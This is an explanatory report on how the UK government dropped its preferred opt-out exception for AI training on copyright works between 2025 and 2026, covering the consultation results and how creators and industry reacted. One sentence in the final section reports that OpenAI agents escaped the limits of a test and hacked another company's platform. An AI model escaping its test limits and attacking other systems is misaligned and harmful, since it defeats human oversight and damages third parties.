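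The government's findings on option 1 were less favourable to campaigners. It thought this option could bring creative businesses more income, with the largest rights holders likely to benefit most. It also thought developers might delay their models or withdraw them from Britain. Meta had cancelled the European release of a Llama model in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Nobody could say how likely such delays or withdrawals were, and the government noted that companies had not left the EU in response to its transparency rules. It also doubted that developers could list every copyright work they had used, which was close to what several creators' organisations were asking for.

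Ministers could no longer promise that option 3 would deliver the bargain they had offered in 2024. They thought the cost of licences and disclosure might still keep the leading developers from training in Britain. In the worst case they described, small British AI firms would struggle to pay for checking opt-outs and to find enough data, while their largest competitors continued training abroad.

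## Why did the government drop the opt-out as its preferred option?

Ministers announced on 18 March 2026 that they no longer preferred option 3, but they had stopped defending it almost a year earlier. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) notes that people close to Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said so in May 2025. This leaves open why the government gave up its preference in the spring of 2025 and why it had still chosen no alternative ten months later.

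### Ministers' first regrets

On 5 May 2025 the Guardian reported, citing a source close to Kyle, that he now saw the opt-out as only one of several possibilities (Courea and Milmo, 2025, *Ministers reconsider changes to copyright law after backlash*). The article called this a further concession to artists before the next week's vote on the data bill. The Guardian's publisher belonged to the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, so the paper had an interest in the story, but Kyle soon confirmed the report in Parliament.

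On 22 May Kyle told MPs he regretted that naming a preferred option had made him appear to take a side. The Labour MP Alison Hume asked him to confirm "once and for all" that the government had abandoned the opt-out. Kyle replied that he had believed it could bring creators and AI companies together, "but I now accept that that is not the case", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He had given up the main political argument for the opt-out, option 3, that it balanced two interests, but he did not say that the government had abandoned it.

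Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, went further on 3 June, telling media executives that she and Kyle had "no preferred option in mind" and would hold roundtables with the creative industries to develop legislation (*Lisa Nandy speech at Media & Telecoms 2025 and Beyond Conference*, 2025). If a plan did not work for those industries, she added, "it will not work for us". On 14 July she told guests at UK Music's summer party that the government would not change copyright law without the sector's support (UK Music, *Culture Secretary Says Government Will Not Press Ahead With Copyright Law Shake-up*, 2025). She made a similar promise to MPs, saying "we will not do it" of any plan that failed creatives (Westminster Brief, *Creative copyright*).

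Taken literally, Nandy's promise offered the creative industries a veto, though she never explained who would exercise it in a sector where musicians and record labels often disagreed. Ministers also gave up little by making these promises, because Option 3 was only a proposal and no AI company lost anything when the government stopped preferring it. In May and June the government was still using its Commons majority to defeat Beeban Kidron's transparency duty, which could have led to real obligations.

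### The human rights letter of September 2025

On 15 September 2025, before Donald Trump's state visit to Britain, more than 70 creators and creative organisations wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Music Week's *UK stars & creative organisations call on PM to protect copyright* lists Mick Jagger, Paul McCartney, Elton John, Kate Bush, Sting and Annie Lennox among the signatories, along with UK Music, the News Media Association and Getty Images. They accused the government of violating creators' human rights by failing to stop AI companies copying their work.

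The signatories relied on three treaties. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives authors a right to protection of their moral and material interests in their work. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protects works without registration or any other formality. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, protects people's possessions. To show that possessions include copyright, the signatories cited a case brought by two founders of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay.

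They reasoned that a state can breach these rights by failing to enforce its laws as well as by changing them. In their view, ministers had done this by removing Kidron's amendments from the data bill, because creators could not enforce their copyright if they could not find out what developers had copied.

This argument was more persuasive as a moral complaint than as a legal threat. Parliament has never made the 1966 covenant part of British law, so creators cannot sue under it. The European Convention allows governments to interfere with property in the public interest, and much of the copying had taken place abroad. The Berne Convention might have offered a better argument against option 3, since a rule that protects a work from AI training only if its owner opts out looks like one of the formalities the convention forbids. But EU countries belong to the same convention and had still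 adopted an opt-out.

The signatories asked Starmer why the government would take no steps to make the existing law enforceable, and said they were not asking him to explain the consultation or the preferred option. Their letter therefore mainly continued the fight over transparency. It also came too late to explain the change on the opt-out. Five days earlier, Nandy had told the Commons culture committee that the government no longer had a preferred option, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026).

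### A new technology secretary

Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle in a reshuffle earlier that month. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that in November she said creators were right to expect payment for their work and that she and Nandy were "resetting the discussion". Kendall had not spent the spring defending the government's plan, which probably made it easier for her to sound conciliatory. But Kyle had already conceded in May that the opt-out would not bring the two sides together, so Kendall's appointment cannot explain why the government dropped it.

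Kyle had also started the meetings that Kendall inherited. He and Nandy held two roundtables in July for academics and the creative, media and AI sectors, and a third followed in September. In June he had written to the Commons culture committee about a working group for parliamentarians (Kyle, 2025, *Letter from Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*), and ministers met MPs in October and peers in November.

Four technical working groups, with more than 50 members in total, each met once between 24 November and 4 December. They discussed technical standards for controlling the use of works, transparency, licensing, and wider support for creatives. Their members came from music, publishing, film, visual art, video games, research and technology, but the UK government did not publish the number from each. Kidron had criticised the groups in September for being too heavily American, according to The Trichordist's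 *Top UK artists urge Starmer to protect their work*, a summary of a Guardian report.

### What did the 11,520 responses show?

On 15 December 2025, Kendall published a progress statement with results from the consultation, as the Data Act required. She told MPs in UK Parliament's *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many countries were struggling with the issue and that there was no clear consensus, but she did not announce a policy.

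The government had received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. It had promised that people would read every response without using AI, and about 80 intellectual property officials and analysts did so, sorting the comments by theme. In December they reported the preferences of online respondents only. In March 2026 they added the preferences they could identify in the emails.

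| Option | Online survey only, December 2025 | Online and email, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 1: licences always required | 88% | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | 0.5% | Lowest support; no percentage given |
| 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| No preference stated | 1.5% | No percentage given |

If both columns show shares of everyone who responded, roughly three in ten emails supported option 1 and about as many supported option 0, a much more even split than in the online survey. The two options were also closer than they sound. According to the UK government, many people who chose option 1 were happy with existing copyright law and wanted transparency rules to help them enforce it.

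These figures do not measure British public opinion, because respondents chose to take part, whereas a polling company tries to find a sample that resembles the population. Creators had a strong reason to respond, and their organisations urged them to. More than 3,000 responses drew on template letters or template survey answers that organisations had circulated, and the government counted each one separately.

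However, the templates cannot explain the whole result. Even if 3,000 of them had come through the online survey and all had chosen option 1, removing them would leave option 1 with about 83% of the remaining online responses and option 3 with about 4%. People who sent a union's template letter may also have fully agreed with it.

The larger distortion was that most respondents were creators or rights holders. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 2 or option 3, but there were far fewer of them. The results are therefore good evidence that creators opposed the plan strongly and in large numbers. They also show that few people took the trouble to defend it, since only about 300 online respondents chose the government's proposal.

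### Kendall and Nandy before the Lords committee

Kendall and Nandy appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026. Baroness Keeley, its chair, asked whether they would follow Australia, which had ruled out a broad text and data mining exception in October 2025. They would not commit to doing so. Reuters' *Britain seeks 'reset' in copyright battle between AI and creators* (2026) reported that Kendall called the government's new approach a "reset".

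Both ministers regretted how the government had begun. Nandy said it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). Kendall thought it had probably been wrong to announce a preferred option, especially when it was "not a terribly popular" one. These admissions were partly about tactics, since a minister can regret announcing a policy too early without thinking it a bad policy.

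The government also had practical doubts. Nandy said the opt-out presented difficulties that ministers had not anticipated or fully understood, and that they did not have "a workable opt-out proposal on the table". Oliver Ilott, the technology department's director-general for AI, explained the central problem. If opting out is difficult, the burden falls on individual creators, but if it is very easy, "everyone just withdraws their material" and developers don't get the access that the exception was meant to provide.

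Ilott also described a blogger who reviews a novel and quotes a passage from it. Nothing in the blog's metadata separates the novelist's words from the blogger's, so a developer might not know that the novelist had opted out.

Campaigners had been raising similar problems since before the consultation opened, and the consultation paper had acknowledged weaknesses in the tools, so at least some of the difficulties Nandy called unanticipated had been foreseen. Ministers had promised not to introduce the exception without a workable opt-out, and a year later they did not have one. Pinsent Masons' *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’* noted that they had not found a workable way to provide transparency either.

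Kendall added that many AI companies, large and small, did not support the opt-out. Neither minister promised to choose a new policy by March. Nandy said they would not rush and risk making "a mess".

### The last weeks before the deadline

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its conclusions on 6 March, after hearing 21 witnesses and receiving 29 written submissions. It found that nobody had made the case for a new exception for AI training or for wider reform of copyright law. It was not convinced that copyright was the main constraint on AI investment in Britain, or that weakening it would by itself greatly expand the AI sector. Creators were already suffering harm, and the committee thought it would be "a poor bet" to sacrifice Britain's creative capacity "for speculative AI gains".

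They supported this judgement by comparing the AI sector with the much larger creative industries, as the campaigners usually did. Their finding that the evidence was weak does not depend on that comparison, and the government later reached a similar view in its impact assessment.

Peers asked the government to immediately rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and to publish a final decision on AI and copyright within a year. They also wanted a transparency duty, protection against digital replicas and harmful imitations of a creator's style, and a licensing market that works for individuals and small firms. According to Music Week's *UK Music welcomes House Of Lords report highlighting 'clear and present danger'*, they did not consider the EU's opt-out a workable model for Britain and suggested Australia's approach as a possible alternative.

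The committee had also heard that the proposal was already doing damage, though it was not yet law. Reema Selhi of DACS, the visual artists' collecting society, said that DACS had approached companies with image generators about licences, and many had replied that they would wait for the outcome of the consultation. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association accused the government of being "complicit in creating uncertainty". Both had an interest in ending discussion of an exception, but Selhi was describing actual negotiations. If she was right, ministers had a reason to rule out the opt-out before deciding what to do instead.

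A minority of witnesses were more worried about haste. Alina Trapova, a copyright academic at University College London, warned against "regulating for the sake of regulating" and urged policymakers to slow down.

On 10 March, the opening day of the London Book Fair, authors protested with a book called *Don't Steal This Book*. Vaz (2026), an MP who visited the fair, writes in an account also titled *Don't Steal This Book* that it contained a list of nearly 10,000 authors followed by blank pages. Ed Newton-Rex, who had organised the silent album, also organised this protest. Publishers displayed copies on their stands, and Oxford University Press' *Emphasizing our expertise and community at London Book Fair 2026* (2026) gives the print run as 1,000.

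*'Don't Steal This Book'* (Mouriquand, 2026) reports that the book's back cover read "The UK government must not legalise book theft to benefit AI companies". The track titles of the silent album had formed almost the same sentence a year earlier. Eight days before the government's deadline, the authors were probably too late to change much in its report. Ministers had already said they had no preferred option, but they had not promised to rule out the opt-out, so the authors could still ask for that promise.

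### What the government decided on 18 March 2026

In the March 2026 report, ministers wrote that a broad exception with an opt-out was no longer their "preferred way forward". They cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad. They said they would not reform copyright law until they were confident the changes would meet their objectives, so the existing law stayed in force.

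The government did not rule out introducing the opt-out later. It was firmer on option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out, proposing "not to take forward this option at this time". It also decided not to change the law on models trained abroad for now, which meant rejecting an important part of option 1. The law firm Osborne Clarke concluded that "all options remain on the table".

The UK government also discussed a narrower exception, which was the most popular option among respondents who suggested an alternative. It might cover scientific research or public-interest work such as finding harmful content online. Ministers suggested that they could word it to exclude copying songs for a model that generated competing music. They had not defined its limits or assessed its effects.

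Ministers had become more cautious on transparency since January, when Nandy told peers that the government had committed itself to legislation and had "not yet heard a reason not to do that". In March, ministers proposed to develop best practice with industry, which would inform "any future potential legislation".

In her written statement to Parliament, Kendall gave a simpler explanation. She said that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out, that "we have listened", and that talks with creatives, AI firms and others had shaped the government's approach. The government therefore no longer had a preferred option, she said, and would do further work in four areas. She did not mention the gaps in the evidence, which ministers had discussed at length in the report published that day.

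Kendall selectively cited the Lords committee as recognising that it would take time to get the policy right. The committee had agreed that the government should gather evidence before deciding, but it had also criticised "prolonged uncertainty" and asked ministers to rule out the opt-out in the meantime. The law firm Lewis Silkin summed up the result as "more consultation, for an indefinite period" in *Unfinished works UK government kicks AI copyright reform down the road* (2026).

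### How convincing were the government's reasons?

The evidence for option 3 was thin. Ministers did not know how much AI investment a new exception would attract or how much the country would gain. They could not predict how many works would remain available once owners had opted out. They were also unsure how copyright affected businesses that used AI, particularly as more of them adopted AI agents that act with little supervision.

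But the evidence had been no better in December 2024, when ministers preferred the opt-out (option 3) and had not yet published a full economic assessment. By 2026 they seem to have wanted more proof before imposing a policy that creators had clearly rejected.

Unresolved court cases and new EU rules gave the government a better reason to wait. More than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun in American courts, most of them about fair use. If developers lost, the licensing market could grow and a British exception could then undercut it, while if they won, they would have little reason to move their training to Britain. The EU's transparency rules had recently taken effect, its courts were still interpreting its own opt-out, and Getty's appeal against Stability AI was pending in London.

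Ministers also pointed to growth in licensing, though they admitted that companies published too little about their deals for anyone to assess the effect. All these developments continued or began after the consultation closed. They help explain why the government made no new choice in March 2026, but they explain less well why Kyle had given up his preference by May 2025.

### How much was due to the campaign?

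The timing suggests that opposition from creators was the main cause of that first change. By 5 May 2025 ministers had faced the silent album, the Make It Fair front pages, a defeat in the Lords and thousands of hostile consultation responses. The open letter from more than 400 artists and Elton John's "absolute losers" interview came later that month, after the Guardian had reported the shift. They cannot have caused it, but they may have encouraged Kyle to admit it publicly on 22 May.

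In May, ministers also wanted to get the data bill through Parliament. Dropping their preference for the opt-out was an easy concession to offer critics while refusing them a transparency duty. But ministers needed to offer a concession because of the campaign inside and outside Parliament.

Divisions within the technology industry made it easier for the government to drop option 3. Some companies would have accepted a version of it, but OpenAI and others opposed it. Ministers could hardly present it as a compromise when so many on both sides rejected it. If the largest AI companies had firmly supported it, the government might have defended it for longer.

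The practical objections mattered too, though they are hard to separate from the campaign because campaigners had done so much to publicise them. Ilott told peers that an opt-out could burden individual creators, which was one of the campaigners' main complaints. He also objected that an easy opt-out might leave developers with too little material, as several AI companies had.

Ministers have mostly credited the creative industries with the change. "We got it wrong," Nandy said at a festival in London on 1 June 2026, according to Screen Daily. She had reason to please an audience interested in film and television, but Kyle had made a similar admission to MPs a year earlier, as had Kendall to peers in January.

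Opposition to the opt-out explains much less of what the government did next. Ministers declined to adopt option 1, which 81% of consultation respondents supported, because they feared that AI companies might delay their models or withdraw them from Britain. They also ignored the Lords committee's request to rule out the opt-out. The committee published the government's reply in May 2026, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* found that ministers had largely repeated what they wrote in March.

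## How did campaigners receive the March 2026 decision?

Nearly every creative organisation that commented on the decision of 18 March 2026 welcomed it, and most asked for more in the same statement. Several unions and authors' bodies treated it as a victory. Music and publishing trade bodies were relieved, but wanted ministers to promise not to replace the opt-out with another exception. Ed Newton-Rex, who organised the silent album, complained that the government had only postponed a decision.

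Much of the disagreement was over a few words in the March 2026 report. Ministers no longer preferred the opt-out, but they had not ruled it out. They also had not strengthened copyright law or required AI developers to disclose what they trained on.

### What ministers had ruled out

The government dropped its preference for the opt-out but did not rule it out, as the Lords committee had asked twelve days earlier. Ministers could therefore return to the opt-out later without breaking a promise.

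Lawyers disagreed about which options the decision had ruled out. Osborne Clarke thought every option was still available. Simmons & Simmons wrote in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that the government had shelved option 3, the exception with an opt-out, and ruled out option 2, the broad exception without one. Computer Weekly also described option 2 as "formally ruled out". Reed Smith called the opt-out "dead" in the full title of its *UK Copyright and AI Report*. DLA Piper (2026) wrote more cautiously that there was "no current proposal for a specific copyright exception for AI training".

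The UK government's own wording settles most of this.

| Possible policy | What ministers wrote | What that left open |
|---|---|---|
| Option 0: no change | It continues "in the absence of any new legislation" | Ministers could still propose a new law |
| Option 1: British copyright rules for models trained abroad | No change to copyright law "at this time" | They would keep the issue under review |
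| Option 2: broad exception | "not to take forward this option at this time" | They made no promise about later |
| Option 3: exception with opt-out | "no longer the government's preferred way forward" | They were not pursuing it, but had not excluded it |
| A narrower exception, for example for research | They would gather more evidence | They were still considering it |

Osborne Clarke was right about the long term because ministers did not permanently exclude any of the four options, while DLA Piper was right about the present. Simmons & Simmons and Computer Weekly were right that option 2 was "ruled out" only if that meant for the time being. Reed Smith's word "dead" went further than anything ministers had written.

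Ministers were firmer about option 2 than about option 3, the opt-out that had caused the protests. They never wrote that they would not take the opt-out forward, and only repeated the condition from their consultation that it would have to meet their objectives. Two months later, the government was still saying only that it had no preference for the opt-out, according to Baroness Keeley, the Lords committee's chair.

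Campaigners who wanted a commitment had not received one, but the opt-out may still prove to be "dead". Lisa Nandy had promised not to change copyright law without the creative industries' support, and ministers would find it hard to explain returning to an option that 3% of respondents had chosen.

Some news reports made the retreat sound more complete than it was, as in Q Radio's headline *Plans to let AI firms use music without permission abandoned by government*. Three percent of respondents had chosen the opt-out as their preferred option. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Gov't Says AI Training Opt-Out Is Out* reported that the other 97% had rejected it, although some of them had stated no preference.

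### Unions and authors' bodies

The Writers' Guild of Great Britain was among the most enthusiastic campaigners. Its general secretary, Ellie Peers, called the retreat "a win for collective action" and said the government had listened to thousands of creators, including many of the Guild's members. She also asked for certainty "as a matter of urgency" (Advanced Television, *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI*, 2026).

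Peers welcomed the government's recognition that transparency was vital to enforcing the law, which was a generous reading of its position. Ministers had agreed only that more transparency could help rights holders assert their rights, and had offered to develop best practice with industry rather than legislate.

The Society of Authors called the decision a "hard-won moment for authors and creators", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UK government reverses course on stance to let AI companies train*. Its chief executive, Anna Ganley, was hopeful about the four areas of further work that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had announced in her written statement to the UK Parliament:

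- a consultation on digital replicas;
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content;
- a review of how creators can control their work online, including transparency about training data;
- a working group on how independent creators and small creative organisations can license their work.

Ganley said all four had "the potential to support" policies the society had campaigned for, but did not say that the government had adopted any of them.

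These plans help explain why some organisations were pleased even though the law had not changed. Performers, for instance, had long worried about imitations of their faces and voices, a problem that neither outcome of the opt-out dispute would have resolved. BECS, the performers' collecting society, welcomed both the change on the opt-out and the government's willingness to consider a new right over a person's likeness.

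The National Union of Journalists (NUJ) called the decision "a very welcome change in approach". Its general secretary, Laura Davison, wanted ministers to include unions in their future working groups, according to InPublishing's *Organisations respond to government report on AI and copyright*. In its consultation response, the union had asked for an opt-in that journalists could later withdraw. That would have gone well beyond existing law, and a withdrawal would be hard to apply to a model that had already trained on an article.

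Bectu, which represents behind-the-scenes workers in film, television and theatre, said the government would "not proceed" with the opt-out (Bectu, 2026). This was true for the time being, but firmer than the government's own wording. The British Copyright Council was more careful, welcoming a decision to "hold off" introducing exceptions.

### Relief with conditions

UK Music's chief executive, Tom Kiehl, was "delighted" that the government had "scrapped" the plan. In the same statement he urged ministers to "rule out resurrecting this plan throughout their period in office", according to MusicRadar's *Push the reset button on the debate on AI and copyright*. He evidently thought the plan could return and wanted a firmer commitment than the promise Nandy had made at UK Music's summer party.

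Jo Twist, chief executive of the BPI, the record labels' association, told Computer Weekly she was "pleased" that the government had formally changed its position. She did not want any kind of text and data mining exception "further down the line". Kiehl objected only to alternative exceptions that would harm music creators and rights holders, so he, unlike Twist, might have accepted a well-drafted exception for medical research.

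Organisations representing individual musicians were less celebratory. Q Radio reported that the Ivors Academy called the decision a "first step" that avoided the "worst outcome". The Musicians' Union asked for collective licensing that would protect individual artists and "not just major rights holders". Both belong to the Council of Music Makers, which had spent the autumn attacking the labels' deals with AI companies. The government's announcement did not affect those deals.

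Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, described the decision as a "pause". He said the government had consulted his union in detail before announcing it, and that selling out the creative industries to benefit American technology companies would have been "an act of national self-sabotage". He wanted ministers to follow the pause with a "firm commitment" to copyright and to performers' related rights in their recordings. He also asked them to support collective licences negotiated through unions.

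Equity had a practical reason to prefer that route. It said in a statement, reproduced in The Canary's *Equity welcomes government backpedalling on AI training* (2026), that collective agreements, including its own, already covered 90% of British film and television production. Equity also said the announcement reassured creators that AI developers must pay to use their work, but British law did not require this of developers who trained in America, either before or after the announcement.

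Mandy Hill, president of the Publishers Association, called the retreat a victory over "the self-interest of a handful of large corporations". She added that the government had not entirely ruled out letting developers train on copyright works without a licence, and insisted that the existing law was clear. The law is fairly clear about commercial training in Britain, but the largest models are trained elsewhere.

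Owen Meredith of the News Media Association overstated the decision when he said the government had taken the opt-out "off the table". Sajeeda Merali, chief executive of the PPA, the magazine publishers' association, used the same phrase more cautiously. She said that taking the option off the table "would represent important progress" and asked for clearer direction soon on what would replace it.

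### The research exception

Publishers and record labels worried that a new exception for research might replace the opt-out. On 6 March The Times had reported that officials were considering a "commercial research exception". This would have let developers train on copyright works without permission and required licences only before they sold the resulting products.

Sophie Jones, the BPI's director of strategy, called this "deeply troubling". In her view, developers would gain "even more power to steal music" than under the opt-out. Music Business Worldwide reported her comments but confused the two proposals. It said the government's original plan required a licence before a product reached the market, but that plan, Option 3, required no licence for works whose owners had not opted out.

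Jones's argument was reasonable. Under option 3, a songwriter who managed to opt out could at least have refused before training began. The exception The Times described, like a similar proposal from CREATe, would have delayed negotiation until the model was finished.

On 18 March Meredith asked the government to reject any exception for "science and research" or "commercial research", which he thought could be even more harmful than the opt-out. He repeated this to The Times, according to PetaPixel's *UK Creatives Score Victory Against AI Companies in Training Dispute* (2026).

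The narrower exception in the March 2026 report was much less threatening than the one The Times had described. The UK government wrote that an exception focused on research could not be used to train general-purpose models, and that it could exclude models that generate competing work. It was also unlikely to cover AI summaries of news. Developers would have needed lawful access to the material, and ministers suggested stating explicitly that pirated copies did not count.

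Meredith's warning therefore fits the newspaper report better than the government's description, though ministers called that description "only illustrative". Publishers had spent early 2025 campaigning against a preference the government had already announced, so it made sense for them to object before it announced another.

Some exceptions would have affected some campaigners more than others. Hill also runs Cambridge University Press, which publishes academic journals, and academic publishers earn much of their money from researchers and their libraries. A research exception could matter more to these publishers than to a record label, even if it excluded every music generator.

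### Complaints that nothing had been settled

Newton-Rex described the government's decision more accurately than any other campaigner who commented. He told The Times that dropping the preferred option was "certainly welcome", but that "virtually everything is still on the table, including the opt-out", and that ministers were "just kicking the can down the road".

He also thought the delay did harm. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, he said the market for training licences could reach its full potential only when the government committed to the existing law. Developers that expect an exception soon have a reason to put off paying for licences.

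There was some evidence for this. The Society of Authors had said in its response to the consultation that the proposed options were creating uncertainty, with "a direct adverse impact" on the market. DACS had reported that some image generator companies were waiting for the outcome before discussing licences. After the 18 March decision, those companies could keep waiting, though they now looked less likely to get the material free under a British opt-out.

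Publishers' Licensing Services, which runs collective licences for publishers, was more optimistic. Its chief executive, Tom West, said there was "no market failure" and that licensing was already growing. The week before the announcement, his organisation had launched the first stage of a collective AI licence at the London Book Fair, and he said publishers were beginning to sign up. West had an interest in promoting the licence, but his account is compatible with Newton-Rex's, since a market can grow and still be smaller than it would be under settled rules.

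Responses to the consultation suggest that progress on licensing varied by industry. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed material to AI companies or were in active discussions. The Association of Independent Music, which represents small record labels, said only a few small AI developers had approached its members. Both responses were a year old when the government quoted them.

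ACID (Anti Copying in Design), which campaigns for designers, criticised the decision most harshly. Its co-founder, Dids Macdonald, said "Big Tech will be rubbing their hands in glee" because companies could keep collecting work without new restrictions. In a statement carried by BPMA's *AI & Copyright* (2026), ACID still called the decision a short-term win because creators kept their existing legal protection. But it pointed out that most people who work alone or run small firms cannot afford to enforce that protection.

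ACID also believed the government had promised to gather evidence and consult further within twelve months, but Kendall's statement contained no such deadline. She gave dates for some of the work on digital replicas and labelling, but none for a decision on copyright reform.

### No duty to disclose

The complaint that little had changed was strongest on transparency, which Beeban Kidron had demanded through five votes in the Lords. More than 90% of those who answered the consultation's question about disclosure thought developers should reveal the sources of their training data. After the March 2026 report, British law still did not require developers to do so.

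Ministers expected foreign rules to help. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish training summaries that name the main public datasets they used and describe their web crawlers. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires a more general summary, including whether the datasets contain copyright material. Both apply to companies that want to operate in those markets, so British creators can read the summaries too.

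Neither law requires a list of individual works. An illustrator might learn that a developer had used a collection of several billion web pages, but not whether it included her drawings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, a policy page published after the decision, UK Music dismisses the European requirement as "a vague overview" and asks for a legal duty to keep records that identify individual works, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

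Some respondents to the consultation had suggested a compromise in which companies would publish a list of their datasets and disclose more about a particular work when its owner asked, much as people can ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. This would partly answer developers' objection that a complete public list would be unmanageable. But developers would still have to be able to find one song or drawing among billions of items, and small AI firms told the government they could not afford to do that accurately.

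The government's transparency working group had agreed that disclosure should be useful in practice but had not agreed how detailed it should be. That disagreement gave ministers a reason to take more time over the details, but not to retreat from the commitment to legislate that Nandy had described in January.

UK Music also says on its policy page that "ruling out bad policy is not the same as establishing a good one". That is a fair criticism of the government, though it implies that ministers had ruled out the opt-out when they had only stopped preferring it.

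### Who did not comment?

Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa do not appear to have responded to the decision personally. MusicRadar, Music Business Worldwide and PetaPixel all mentioned some of them in recalling the campaign, but none reported a new statement from them. Trade bodies and unions made nearly all the statements, a marked change from the previous spring.

No statement from Kidron on the decision could be found either. Her main demand had been transparency, so she may not have shared UK Music's delight.

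The same is true of the Association of Photographers, DACS and BAPLA, which represents picture libraries. Even PetaPixel, a photography website, turned to Meredith and Newton-Rex for comment. The three organisations may have written to their members or published something that the press did not report. CEPIC, an international association of picture agencies, told creators in a short summary, *Key takeaways from the UK Government’s 18 March 2026 report on copyright* (2026), that the opt-out had been "dropped" and that the government had no preferred option. CEPIC did not say whether it was satisfied.

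### Complaints from the technology industry

AI companies' representatives were also unhappy about the delay. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told Computer Weekly that the UK must not leave the matter unresolved while its competitors moved ahead. He said the government's ambition to lead the G7 in adopting AI required "a clear and enabling framework", and called for a "reset".

Meredith had cited the same ambition to support the opposite policy, arguing that people would trust AI models more, and so be more willing to use them, if developers licensed high-quality news. Neither man offered evidence in his statement. Few businesses had told the government that copyright was holding back their use of AI, so Walker's case was probably stronger for companies that wanted to train models in Britain than for those that only wanted to use them.

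Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said it was "disappointing that a more concrete way forward hasn't yet been found", but praised the government's determination to get the policy right. The coalition's members wanted to compete with companies in countries with looser rules, according to City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash*.

Advertising agencies had interests on both sides, since they produce creative work and use AI to make it. Their association, the IPA, agreed with shelving the opt-out but was disappointed that the government needed more time. In *IPA responds to Government report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the association's legal director, Lindsay, called the subject "a tricky one" and was not surprised that the "saga" was continuing.

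Newton-Rex and Walker therefore both wanted a decision soon, but hoped for different ones. The delay nominally favoured creators, because the existing law stayed in force, but it did little harm to the largest AI companies while they trained abroad. It was harder on small British AI firms that could not easily move their training, and on individual creators who had neither a licensing deal nor the money to sue.

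## What has happened to the campaign's other demands since March 2026?

When Liz Kendall announced in March 2026 that the government no longer had a preferred option, she also promised further work in four areas. By early December the government had missed its first deadline and did not appear to have published results in any of them. In *A reset not a retreat on AI copyright*, the lobby group techUK had called all four areas important but questioned from the start whether ministers would find agreement on them any more easily.

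In her written statement to UK Parliament, Kendall set dates only for the work on digital replicas and labelling.

| Area | Promise in March 2026 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas | A consultation in the summer | Late; at the end of November the culture department was promising to start before the new year |
| Labelling AI content | A taskforce, with an interim report in the autumn | No report appears to have come out; in October MPs were still asking about progress in setting up the taskforce |
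| Creator control and transparency | A review, with no date | Work was continuing in August, still with no publication date |
| Independent creatives | A working group, with no date | In August the government said it was setting one up |

### Who was in charge?

In May 2026 the technology secretary, Kendall, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, shared responsibility for AI and copyright. On 12 May they sent a joint letter on the subject to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. By August Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the departments had changed too.

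Nandy was still culture secretary, and her department had added "Digital" to its name. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade answered a petition about AI training that month. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior technology minister, became minister for AI and began attending Cabinet. According to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), he worked in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department.

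In September, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, told ALCS that her committee's role was to "hold the Government's feet to the fire". On 13 October she wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, to ask which minister and department now led on AI and copyright. The culture department had said only that it would work with others.

Dinenage asked six questions in her letter. One was who was responsible, and another was how the government would make sure its AI strategy reflected copyright and creators' interests. The other four were about the consultation on replicas, the labelling taskforce, collective licensing and the review of creator control. She asked for answers by 30 October, but Murray does not appear to have published any.

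Campaigners cared who was in charge because much of what they had won was ministers' promises. Nandy had said the government would not change copyright law without the creative industries' support. If the business department or the Cabinet Office now made the decision, her promise might count for less. No minister had withdrawn it, though, and there is no public evidence that Burnham's government wanted to bring back the opt-out.

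The music and publishing industries also no longer had the government's attention on AI largely to themselves. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company's platform. She also asked about a conflict of interest at a public research agency. In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the chair of the business committee that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. Neither letter mentioned copyright, but both were about other subjects, so this does not show that ministers had lost interest in it.

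Some parliamentarians tried to get it back. Baroness Keeley, chair of the Lords committee, appealed to the new prime minister in Rolling Stone UK on 17 August. The title of her article, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026), suggests she was asking him to act for musicians in particular.

On 30 November, Burnham wrote about AI to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons select committees (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). In a statement from his office the same day, he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It did not include copyright, and a songwriter could not learn from incident disclosures whether a developer had copied her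 song.

### Digital replicas

Kendall's most concrete promise was a consultation on digital replicas. Narayan repeated it in a written answer on 22 May, transcribed by Parallel Parliament, saying the government would launch the consultation in the summer. The government had not launched it by the end of the summer.

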